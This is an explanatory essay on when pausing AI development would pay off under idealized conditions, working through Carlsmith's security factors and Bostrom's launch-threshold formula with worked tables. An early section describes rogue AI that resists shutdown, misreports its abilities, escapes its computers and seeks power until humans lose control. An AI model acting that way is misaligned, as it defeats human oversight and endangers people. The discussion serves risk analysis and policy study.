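# When capability restraint is desirable under idealized conditions

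## What capability restraint is, and what the idealized conditions assume

Capability restraint is the deliberate slowing, pausing or steering of artificial intelligence (AI) development so that safety work has more time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses it in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Restraint can take many forms besides a global ban. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) includes slowing progress overall, for example through reduced funding, moving people and money from riskier projects to others, and halting particular kinds of work until researchers are highly confident that it is safe. A single company can practise restraint by spending its lead over rivals on safety work. Governments can impose it on companies, and states can agree on it with each other.

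Much of the argument over restraint is about whether anyone could make it work. But even if it worked perfectly, with every developer complying and the pause ending when it should, in many cases it would still be unclear whether to pause, when to start and for how long. This is because people would keep dying of disease and old age during a pause, and other dangers to humanity would remain.

### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

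The case for restraint starts from worry about superintelligence, which Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines as AI much better than any human expert at practically every mental task that leaves room for improvement (tic-tac-toe, for example, does not). The hoped-for benefits of superintelligence include cures for diseases, an end to poverty and much faster science. Carlsmith gives special weight to what he calls transition benefits, meaning help with the arrival of advanced AI: making the next generation of systems safe, improving cooperation between governments, and dealing with other urgent threats to human survival.

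Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intended it to have. An AI has "gone rogue", in Carlsmith's terms, when it seeks power in ways that neither its designer nor its user intended. It might resist shutdown, misreport its abilities, or try to escape the computers it runs on. Power helps with almost any goal, so capable systems with very different aims could all have some incentive to seek it. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people end up sidelined or dead. This could happen even if many systems went rogue separately and competed with one another, as long as they held all the power between them. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AI as loss of control, though he points out that rogue behaviour becomes easier once AIs run the companies or the police.

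Loss of control on this scale would very probably be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Misalignment risk is the probability that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe because its goals are not what people intended. "Launch" here means the moment when people put superintelligence to general use. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concedes that deployment may be gradual and spread over many places, but he models it as a single event to make the trade-offs easier to see.

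### The security factors and the case for restraint

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith lists capability restraint as one of three "security factors" that decide whether a civilization gets through AI development safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It includes research on controlling an AI's motivations and work to harden the wider world against rogue systems. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be, for instance by testing systems for dangerous capabilities. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or redirect development when safety requires it.

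Carlsmith describes each developer as having a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a "safety range", which extends to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation shows where the frontier lies relative to it, and restraint keeps the frontier from moving outside it. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave partly coated in toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight that reveals some of it. Restraint is their ability to stay where they are until the lamp has cleared the way.

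The basic case for restraint is that safety work takes time. If developers reach each new stage before they have learned to make its systems safe, the frontier sooner or later leaves the safety range, and once the systems are powerful enough the result is catastrophe. AI can do much of the safety research, which Carlsmith considers very important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but automated researchers need time too. He argues that critics who admit humanity might, in some realistic scenario, survive only by slowing down, but who reject slowing down even then, are planning to die in that scenario.

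This is a strong argument for being able to pause. It is a weaker argument for pausing at any particular moment, because it leaves open how likely the bad scenarios are, how much safety a year of waiting would add, and what would be lost by waiting. A pause helps only while someone is using the time to make the next step safer. Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with standards that developers can realistically meet before moving to the next level, rather than one long pause after which the old race resumes.

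### The idealized conditions

Carlsmith examines restraint under idealized conditions before he turns to real politics. He assumes that restraint is fully effective across all relevant actors, that people start and stop it by rational decision, and that it does as little harm as possible beyond the harm that comes from slowing AI itself.

If restraint binds every developer, no rival can ignore the pause and catch up. In reality this could happen quite fast. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that pace a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would draw level with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years. (Progress might well slow during a pause, as he says, or speed up if AI did the research.)

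Universal compliance is a large assumption, though it need not go against everyone's self-interest. Carlsmith gives an invented example in which a country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a strong reason to rush as well. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds forty percentage points of extinction risk, and the benefits of coming first may not justify that. In this situation, known as a stag hunt, each side does best to match the other, so mutual restraint can be stable once both sides expect it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Real governments may not see the payoffs as Carlsmith's example describes them, especially if they doubt that the risk exists. Under idealized conditions this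 doubt does not matter, because everyone complies.

The assumption of rational starting and stopping excludes pauses that last too long or end too early. A pause could last too long if, for example, an international body had to approve each new stage of development. To judge whether an American system is safe, the body's staff might need to see the secret methods behind it. The United States would expect those methods to leak to China and might refuse to submit anything, so the pause would continue after the safety work had succeeded. Carlsmith thinks this difficulty could be a serious barrier to cooperation between rivals. A pause could end too early if a change of political leadership took a country out of the agreement before the safety work was done.

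The idealized conditions assume that a pause has no side effects, so its only effects are those of the delay itself, including any gains in safety and any harms. This assumption excludes, among other things, a pause that concentrates power, which is Carlsmith's most salient worry about how restraint could do more harm than good. To enforce restraint worldwide, states might merge all advanced AI work into a single project, or one country might build up overwhelming military strength and police the rest.

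Carlsmith warns that this idealized analysis is "maybe dangerously" distant from practical reality. It is still worth studying because arguments about a pause tend to mix the question of whether delay is good in itself with the question of whether real institutions can deliver it. If a perfect five-year pause would do more harm than good, there is little point in drafting a treaty to secure one. If it would do good, people can argue about enforcement and side effects knowing what they stand to gain. A favourable answer under ideal conditions does not show that an actual proposal is worthwhile, because the proposal's benefits must also outweigh its side effects.

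A civilization that could coordinate this well on AI would presumably also do better at preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but the models keep those risks at their real-world level. Carlsmith notes this oddity and sets it aside. It probably makes waiting look somewhat riskier than it would be in a world that could coordinate so well.

Many familiar objections to restraint therefore do not apply in the idealized case. Grace lists several that she has heard: that slowing down means losing an arms race, that nobody can coordinate the whole world, that a few extra years would make no difference. Carlsmith adds that democracies might cede ground to authoritarian states, that clumsy efforts might provoke a backlash, and that progress might build up during a pause and then reach a society that had not adapted to it. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain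 AI, names the spread of hardware, continuing improvement in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as likely causes. Any of these might be decisive in practice, and Carlsmith thinks that the most important questions about restraint are practical ones. But of these objections, only the claim that extra years would make no difference bears on whether a perfect pause would be desirable.

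### The price of a perfect pause

Even perfect restraint delays the benefits that only safe superintelligence could bring, and the world faces a background hazard in the meantime. For a person, this hazard is the yearly probability of dying before launch, and for humanity it is the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe in that period, for example from an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may come along, but the disease may kill the patient first. The comparison assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would remove most of the hazard.

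How much harm delay does depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count, and delay is bad mainly because some of them will die before the benefits arrive. On the impersonal view, the value of future lives also counts, whoever lives them. An existential catastrophe is then by far the greatest loss, and a few years' delay does little harm unless some other catastrophe comes first. Bostrom analyzes only the person-affecting view in his paper, and he cautions that other factors matter to the overall answer.

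In some cases, waiting is clearly right on either view. Suppose that a launch today would carry a misalignment risk of 50 percent and that each year of research halves the remaining risk. (The proportion by which risk falls in each year of delay is the rate of safety progress, here one half.) The first year of waiting reduces the risk from 50 to 25 percent. During that year, an average person has at most a few percent chance of dying, and humanity has about a tenth of a percent chance of destroying itself by other means, by Carlsmith's estimate. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which consider only people now alive, the best wait in this case is between three and four years under each of four sets of assumptions about how people value additional life.

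If the risk is only 1 percent and safety research has stopped making progress, a year of waiting leaves the risk unchanged while the background hazard continues. There is then no case for waiting if superintelligence would substantially reduce that hazard. If research were still halving the risk every year, the answer could depend on whose interests are counted. Bostrom's calculations still favour an immediate launch in that case, because a reduction of half a percentage point does not make up for a living person's chance of dying in the meantime. Someone who cares mostly about future generations could reasonably wait, since half a percentage point of extinction risk may well exceed a year's worth of all the other threats to humanity.

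In between, the best delay can depend on fine details. If the misalignment risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points, which is close to what Bostrom's average person, with forty years left to live, gives up by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is about eight months if every future year of life counts equally, and 2.6 years for people who discount future years at 3 percent annually. If life after launch would also be twice as good as life now, they should launch at once. If they also value each further year of life somewhat less than the one before, the best delay goes back up to about a year. All four calculations use the same misalignment risk and rate of safety progress.

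## The rule for when further delay stops paying

People who could pause AI development perfectly would still need to know when to end the pause. At any moment, they would have to compare how much safer another year of research would make the launch with how likely people are to die during that year. Bostrom starts with a simpler comparison that ignores timing, then builds up to this one.

### Launch now or never

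Bostrom compares the decision about building superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about an operation, because in both cases people are in danger whether they act or wait. About 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. He therefore thinks it is misleading to compare building it to Russian roulette, as several writers have, since a person who refuses to play is safe. The patient's decision also depends on how good life would be after the operation, how the patient feels about risk and how much distant years matter, and each of these has a counterpart in the decision about AI.

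Bostrom's first model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07 percent a year. At that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. He considers this figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

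Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching comes out ahead if

x < 1 − 40/1,400,

which is about 97 percent. At a risk of exactly 97 percent, a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 that people would have anyway.

The limit on acceptable risk rises if life after the launch would also be better. It is 98.6 percent if each year would be twice as good as a year now, and 99.7 percent if each would be ten times as good. The limit falls by much more if superintelligence extends life less. In Bostrom's second set of figures, people can expect 60 more years of life instead of 40, a gain of only 20. The limit then drops to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life would also be twice as good. The very high limits therefore depend on superintelligence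 largely defeating ageing.

They also depend on valuing every expected year equally, so that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Someone who cares less about the thousandth year than about the next ten would not accept a 97 percent chance of death for a chance at 1,400 years.

The larger limitation is that a launch can be better than never launching and still be a bad choice, because waiting might be better than both. If the launch risk is again 50 percent and halves with each year of research, and the average person has a constant 2.5 percent yearly risk of death, or 40 expected remaining years, then an immediate launch gives about 700 expected years of life, far more than the 40 without a launch. But a launch after one year gives about 1,025, and a launch after a little under four years gives about 1,230. Longer delays then give less, with about 1,100 for a launch after ten years.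 So a risk far below the 97 percent limit shows only that superintelligence is worth having at some point.

### A one-off risk against a yearly one

Deciding on timing requires separating two kinds of risk. A transition risk is the one-off danger of making a change, such as having an operation. A state risk is the danger of remaining in a vulnerable condition, such as an untreated disease, and it accumulates as long as the condition lasts. Waiting adds to the state risk but may reduce the transition risk.

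Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimalist model of this trade-off, in which the launch of superintelligence is the transition risk and all other threats are the state risk. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. Each year of delay lowers the first chance and, if safety research is working, raises the second. The best time to launch is when these effects cancel, which happens when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the hazard rate from the other threats.

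Suppose a launch now has an 80 percent chance of success and another year of research would raise this to 82 percent, a relative increase of 2.5 percent. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of dying during that year is less than 2.5 percent. An average person is almost exactly at this break-even point when misalignment risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth a year, which is why the best delay in that case is so short.

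Binder's rule applies to a civilization as well as to a person. With Carlsmith's background hazard of 0.1% a year for humanity, a year of waiting needs to raise the chance of success by only about a thousandth of its current value to be worthwhile.

### The formula for the best delay

Bostrom's timing model measures outcomes in years of life rather than in the chance of success. It uses four quantities:

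- p₀ is the misalignment risk if people launched superintelligence today.
- r is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. After t years of waiting the risk is p(t) = p₀ · exp(−rt).
- m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch, 2.5 percent for a person with 40 years left.
- m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 percent.

At a constant yearly risk of death m₁, a person lives 1/m₁ more years on average. If the remaining misalignment risk is p, launching now therefore gives a person (1 − p)/m₁ expected years.

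Now suppose that people wait a little longer, for a fraction Δ of a year. They gain in two ways. They live through that time, which is worth Δ years. The chance of a successful launch also rises by rpΔ, and since success is worth 1/m₁ years, this adds rpΔ/m₁. Against this, each person has a chance m₀Δ of dying before the launch and losing everything it would have brought, which was worth (1 − p)/m₁. Waiting pays as long as the gains exceed the loss:

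1 + rp/m₁ > m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying both sides by m₁ and collecting the terms that contain p gives

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The right-hand side is the launch threshold, usually written p*. While the remaining risk is above it, people should wait. Once the risk has fallen to p*, they should launch. If the risk is already below p* at the start, the best delay is zero. Otherwise, the time it takes for the risk to fall from p₀ to p* is

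t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The starting risk p₀ appears in the formula for the delay but not in the formula for the threshold, so two worlds with the same hazards and the same rate of safety progress should launch at the same level of risk, however dangerous AI was at the start. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, that level is about 19 percent. A world that starts at 30 percent reaches it in 4.5 years, and one that starts at 90 percent takes about 15.

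The threshold depends on how fast research is going. If research is halving the risk every year, people should wait until the risk is down to 3.4 percent. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, they should accept anything up to 69 percent. They should accept more danger when safety research is slow because most of them would die before a safer launch became possible. The threshold is the point at which waiting longer would do more harm than good, and a launch at that point may still be very dangerous.

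Carlsmith approximates the rule by comparing the yearly fall in misalignment risk, in percentage points, with the background hazard over the same year. This works well when a launch would probably succeed. When it would probably fail, the approximation overstates the progress needed to justify delay, because a person loses less by dying before the launch if the launch would have killed them anyway. At a misalignment risk of 50 percent, the exact rule requires a fall of only about 1.2 percentage points a year, rather than the 2.5 given by the approximation.

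The two models are also closer than they look. If people stopped dying after a successful launch, m₁ would be zero and the threshold would become m₀/(m₀ + r), which is what Binder's rule gives when risk falls at a steady rate. For a person facing a yearly hazard of 2.5 percent, with misalignment risk falling by 10 percent a year, this raises the threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. With a hazard of 0.1 percent instead, for humanity as a whole, it falls to about 0.9 percent. Someone who starts from a risk of 50 percent would then wait about 38 years instead of nine, if research kept up its pace for that long. So the choice of hazard, and with it the choice of whose survival to count, can matter far more than how long people would live after the launch.

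### A worked example

Suppose that the misalignment risk today is 50 percent, with m₀ at 2.5 percent and m₁ at 1/1,400. The results for six rates of safety progress, all arithmetic from the formula, are as follows. The last column combines the chance of living until the launch with the chance that it succeeds. (A yearly fall of 10 percent corresponds to r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the other rates convert in the same way.)

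| Yearly fall in misalignment risk | Launch threshold | Best delay | Average person's chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 50% |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years | 50% |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 55% |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 64% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 88% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 95% |

Bostrom's table of delays covers four of these six rates and matches the formula on all four. In another entry, for a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the table gives a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. This is probably a copying error, because the neighbouring entry, for a starting risk of 80 percent, is correctly listed as 14.3 years.

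The best delay is longest, at about 9.6 years, when research reduces the risk by between 7 and 8 percent a year. It is shorter when progress is much faster or slower. When progress is very fast, little risk soon remains, and waiting another year would expose people to a 2.5 percent chance of death for almost no further reduction in risk. When progress is very slow, even the first year of delay reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. From a starting risk of 50 percent, research has to remove at least 2.3 percent of the risk each year to justify any delay. At 1 percent a year, the first year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, less than half of what the exact rule requires.

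Both fast and slow safety progress lead to an early launch, but the risks are very different. With fast progress, people launch after less than two years at a risk of 1 percent. With slow progress, they launch at once, with a 50 percent chance that everyone dies. Launching is optimal under the formula only because the alternatives are worse for the people concerned. Someone who learned that safety research was slow would have good reason to try to speed it up, but the model leaves out that option because it treats r as fixed.

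A four-year pause could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how fast safety improves. When risk falls by 3 percent a year, the best delay is 4.4 years, but it adds only about 10 years to a life expectancy of 700. It hardly changes the chance of living to see a successful launch, because deaths during the wait almost cancel the gain in safety. When risk falls by 50 percent a year, a shorter delay raises that chance from 50 to 88 percent.

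A moderate mistake about the length of the delay often does little harm too. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay, 9.4 years, gives about 910 expected years of life. Waiting five or fifteen years instead gives about 875, a loss of around 4 percent. An immediate launch gives only 700, so in this example pausing at all matters much more than getting the length exactly right.

### When the answer is never to launch

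If safety research makes no progress, r is zero and the launch threshold becomes 1 − m₁/m₀. This is the same 97 percent threshold as in the choice between launching now and never launching, because those are the only options worth comparing when waiting doesn't reduce the risk. People should launch immediately if the risk is fixed at 95 percent and never launch if it is fixed at 99 percent.

Even very slow progress removes this case. For a starting risk of 99 percent that falls by a tenth of a percent of its value each year, Bostrom's table lists a delay of 58 years rather than "never". As long as risk keeps falling at a steady proportional rate, it must eventually reach the threshold. But an average person would probably be dead by then, so for most people now alive, a 58-year delay would differ little in practice from "never".

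A permanent ban is easier to justify if people have less to gain. If superintelligence would extend life only from 40 years to 60, a risk that stays at 50 percent would justify never launching it. Discounting has a similar effect. For someone who discounts future years at 3 percent annually, the risk above which "never" is best, assuming no safety progress, falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent by the same arithmetic, and Bostrom's discounted table has "never" at 50 percent and above. In Binder's model, however, no risk short of certainty justifies waiting forever, because a constant background hazard would eventually destroy humanity and any chance of escaping it is better than none.

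In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. They think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Their proposed treaty has no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to manage the transition. In the model's terms, they think p₀ is close to one and r will stay close to zero until something other than ordinary research changes it. A critic who accepts the model but rejects the ban must dispute one of those two estimates or deny that anything could raise r later.

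### What the model takes for granted

Carlsmith warns that such models can "smuggle in" assumptions even for readers who are happy to idealize. Bostrom explicitly assumes that people can launch superintelligence whenever they like, that the background hazard stays constant until they do, that safety improves at a steady rate, and that nobody learns anything more about how dangerous the system is. He also treats the launch as a single event and assumes that failure kills everyone and that the hazard drops as soon as the launch succeeds. Changing some of these assumptions makes little difference to the rule, but changing others can reverse its answer.

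The assumption that benefits arrive immediately has little effect on the threshold. New medicines need trials, factories and clinics, so people would keep dying for some time after even a perfect launch. If the cures take ten years to arrive, the threshold in the case of 10 percent yearly progress moves only from 18.6 to 18.5 percent, because delaying the launch by a year still postpones the cures by a year.

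The eventual size of the benefits matters much more. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the years after safe superintelligence is created were still quite dangerous. If people could expect only 60 years of life after a successful launch, the threshold would fall from 18.6 to 6.4 percent, and the best delay for a starting risk of 50 percent would rise from 9.4 to 19.5 years.

For people now alive, the threshold also depends little on the assumption that failure kills everyone. If failure instead left them with the 40 years they would have had anyway but permanently shut them out of the benefits, the threshold would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, because nearly all of what they stand to lose is the extra 1,360 years. An outcome worse than death would make a larger difference. If failure were as bad as success is good, the threshold would fall by half to 9.3 percent, and people should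 wait longer.

Not knowing the true value of p₀ does not by itself undermine the rule. If the rate of progress is known, expected years of life depend only on the average of the possible starting risks. Someone who thinks the starting risk is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent should wait as long as someone who is sure it is 50 percent. Their best waiting times differ only if they can learn more about the risk while they wait, because the first person could then launch earlier if the news is good and wait longer if it is bad.

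Smooth progress is a more fragile assumption. The rule tests whether waiting a little longer would help, and that test is sufficient only if progress does not speed up later. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and research does not reduce it for five years, until a breakthrough cuts it to 1 percent. In the first year waiting brings only deaths, so someone who looked one year ahead would launch at once, for about 700 expected years of life. Someone who waited for the breakthrough would get about 1,230. If progress might come in jumps, people have to compare whole schedules of research, not just look at the next year.

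Bostrom expects the same trade-offs to hold when AI arrives gradually instead of in a single launch. That is plausible if each new step carries a one-off risk that research can reduce in advance, but less so if the danger lasts as long as people use the systems. Bostrom mentions a model by Jones (2024) of the second kind, in which AI speeds up economic growth but brings a constant risk of extinction every year it runs. The choice in that model is how long to run the AI, and delaying the start would not lower the yearly risk unless the time was spent making the systems safer.

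Finally, the model puts all AI on a single scale, so people either have superintelligence with all its benefits or wait with none. Carlsmith thinks this can mislead, since narrower or less autonomous systems might provide many of the same benefits with less danger, though he doubts they would provide as much as their advocates hope. If such systems halved the yearly risk of death during the pause, from 2.5 to 1.25 percent, the launch threshold with 10 percent yearly progress would fall from about 19 to 10 percent. Starting from a misalignment risk of 50 percent, the best delay would then be about 15 years instead of nine.

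## What delay costs people alive today

The argument for haste on behalf of people now alive is that about 170,000 people die every day and safe superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths, so each day of delay means many thousands of preventable deaths. Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone still dies, within a few decades. Hardly anyone disputes the number of deaths, but the other steps need more support. How long a delay the argument rules out depends heavily on the death rate during the delay.

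### From a death toll to a cost of delay

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch, everyone would face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old. On that assumption, about 5.7 million of the world's 8 billion people would still die each year, mainly from accidents and other external causes. The launch would therefore prevent roughly 56 million deaths a year, or nine in ten.

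Most of this loss depends on reversing ageing, because curing one disease of old age leaves a person vulnerable to the others. If ageing continued, as Bostrom assumes in his less optimistic figures, someone who died during a pause would miss out on about 20 extra years of life instead of more than a thousand.

The toll also depends on whether the launch would have succeeded. At a misalignment risk of 50 percent, half of those 56 million people would have died anyway in the catastrophe, so a year's delay adds about 28 million expected deaths. Each percentage point of misalignment risk adds 80 million. A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than about a third of a percentage point. If research removes a tenth of the risk in that year, the risk falls by five points, and the delay prevents 400 million expected deaths while adding 28 million. Once the risk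 is down to 5 percent, another year at the same rate would prevent about 40 million and add about 53 million. The daily death toll is therefore a weak argument for launching while the risk is high, but a much stronger one once the risk is low.

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach people worldwide. The same obstacles would slow the cures that follow the launch of a superintelligence, although it might find ways to shorten the delays. For the average person, even a ten-year lag between launch and cures hardly changes the launch threshold.

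The lag matters more to the very old. Someone who can expect to live another five years has only about a one-in-seven chance of surviving a ten-year lag. If they also discount future years at 3 percent, the highest risk at which they should prefer an immediate launch to no launch falls from 87 percent to 39 percent. The people who need the cures most urgently may therefore gain less from an early launch than one would expect from the daily toll.

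### Which death rate to use

Bostrom starts from an average of 40 remaining years of life and takes the constant yearly risk of death that would produce it, one in 40, or 2.5 percent. Carlsmith uses 0.75 percent, which he gets by dividing the roughly 60 million people who die each year by the 8 billion alive. He thinks Bostrom's figure is much too high, though he says he has not fully worked out why the two differ.

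Both starting points are reasonable, but no constant risk of death fits them both. A constant risk of 2.5 percent a year would mean 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the actual number, while a constant 0.75 percent would give people another 133 years of life on average. The two figures are compatible because the risk of death rises with age. The world's population is fairly young, so only a small share dies in any one year, but those now alive will die at a faster rate as they grow older.

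For a delay of a few years, the lower figure is much more accurate. Both facts fit, for example, an annual risk of death that starts at 0.75 percent and grows by about 3.7 percent of its value each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. About 4 percent of people now alive would then die within five years and 9 percent within ten. At Bostrom's constant rate of 2.5 percent, 12 percent would die within five years and 22 percent within ten. The rising risk takes more than 30 years to reach that rate.

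Bostrom's assumptions strengthen the case for counting deaths this way. If rejuvenation works, an 80-year-old and a child would both gain about 1,400 years from a successful launch. Anyone who dies during the delay would therefore lose about the same number of years, so the total loss depends on how many people die.

In the example where misalignment risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the lower hazard reduces the launch threshold from 19 to 6 percent and lengthens the best delay from about nine years to about 20. But a constant hazard of 0.75 percent is too low over 20 years, because the people waiting would age. With a hazard that rises with age, the best delay is about 15 years and the risk at launch is about 10 percent.

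The change is larger in borderline cases. When the misalignment risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months under Bostrom's hazard and more than eight years under the rising rate. Someone could therefore accept everything else in his model and still reject his general finding that the best delays are modest.

Carlsmith draws a similar conclusion from the lower rate. He estimates that reducing misalignment risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year would justify further delay, and he thinks this is quite easy to achieve for at least some years, though perhaps not for decades.

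### Why the old and the young should want different dates

In the same example, with a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, results differ greatly between people with different life expectancies, which an average doesn't show. The figures come from applying the rule for the best delay, assuming a constant hazard for each person.

| Average years left without superintelligence | Launch threshold | Best delay |
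|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | none |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

A person with five years left should want to launch at once even at a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, because they would probably not live to see a safer attempt. The table understates how long the young should wait, since their risk of death in the next few years is far below their lifetime average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, the same risk Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Postponing the launch by a year therefore doesn't change that person's chance of dying during the year, so until they are older, even slight safety progress is worth waiting for.

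Bostrom says that people who are sick, poor or miserable also have reason to hurry, because they have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from a much better life. He does not claim that people will vote according to these interests, since an old person may rate the danger of AI higher than a young person does, or may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake.

This conflict could also make a delay endless. If the people who control the launch are always neither very old nor very sick, they may have a personal interest in waiting for decades. Bostrom suggests that by the time their preferred date arrives, a new group may be in charge with the same reason to wait. The idealized conditions exclude an irrational failure to end the delay, but here every group would be acting rationally given its own interests.

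### Discounting, better lives and longer lives

The simple reckoning values a year of life equally whenever it comes. Some people care less about distant years for no other reason than that they are distant, an attitude that economists call pure time preference. (The chance of dying first is not part of it, since the model already includes that.) If ρ is the yearly discount rate, the launch threshold becomes

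p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are again the hazards before and after launch and r is the rate of safety progress.

A higher ρ lowers the threshold, so people should wait longer. When ρ is 3 percent, the centuries after a successful launch are worth about 33 years of present life instead of 1,400, while the loss from an early death is nearly as large as before. With Bostrom's 2.5 percent hazard, the best delay in the running example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

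Better lives after launch, by contrast, favor launching sooner. If life would be twice as good, someone who does not discount should launch only about two months sooner, because a span of 1,400 years already outweighs almost everything else. Someone who discounts at 3 percent should launch after 6.7 years instead of 11.3, because much of their benefit comes in the first decades and postponing the better life is a substantial loss.

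Discounting can therefore be a reason either to wait or to hurry. In this example, it becomes a reason to hurry once life after launch would be about 23 percent better than life now. But with the 3 percent discount rate, the best delay never falls below about 3.6 years, however good life after launch would be. Bostrom points out that when life before launch is worth almost nothing by comparison, the main concern is to maximize the chance of reaching the better life.

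At Carlsmith's lower death rate of 0.75 percent a year, the person who discounts at 3 percent and expects life to be twice as good should also wait longer, 11 years instead of 6.7. Each year of waiting reduces the value of a successful launch to that person by 3 percent through discounting, but by only 0.75 percent through the chance of dying.

Most people also value extra years less as they accumulate. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, and some might refuse even with an extra $10,000 for winning. He models this with a standard formula from economics in which a parameter γ measures how quickly the value of additional years declines, and he takes his value for γ, 0.26, from research on health choices. At that value, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times, and the highest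 risk at which launching beats never launching falls from 97 to 93 percent. Someone with this γ would take the coin flip only if winning multiplied their remaining lifespan by at least 2.6.

In Bostrom's tables, treating each additional year of life as worth less than the one before lengthens the best delays and makes immediate launch the right choice less often, but it does not greatly reduce the risk at launch. That result depends on the value of additional years declining slowly. Researchers estimated the rate of decline from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400. If γ, which sets that rate, were 0.5, the 97 percent limit would fall to 83 percent. If years beyond a normal lifespan had almost no value, most of the benefit would disappear.

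### Priority for the worse off

Many philosophers and policy analysts think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the badly off have less to lose if the launch fails, and the old and sick among them cannot wait for a safer one.

According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so they have less time to wait for superintelligence. His argument assumes that its benefits would reach the poor reasonably soon, and he leaves aside how countries would share them. If rich countries received the cures decades earlier, a quick launch would expose the poor to the full risk of catastrophe, and many of them would die before any benefit arrived.

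Priority also depends on how age affects how well off a person is. If people with few years left are worse off, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If people who have already lived long are better off, the young get extra weight and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years so far. It seems more natural to compare their whole lifespans, which are the same.

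On that measure, old people in rich countries are often worse off than young people, because the young can expect decades of further medical progress. Bostrom thinks people around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans, since centenarians have already outlived most people. He considers the overall effect unclear in poor countries, where many infants die.

Bostrom's "full cup" view would change the answer most. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but life much beyond that adds little, like water poured into a full cup. Superintelligence would then offer fewer valuable years, although better ones, and the old would have little left to gain. The young would still have most of their normal lives to lose in a catastrophe, and they would have the stronger claim to priority because they might not reach 70. Bostrom concedes that the best delay would become significantly longer.

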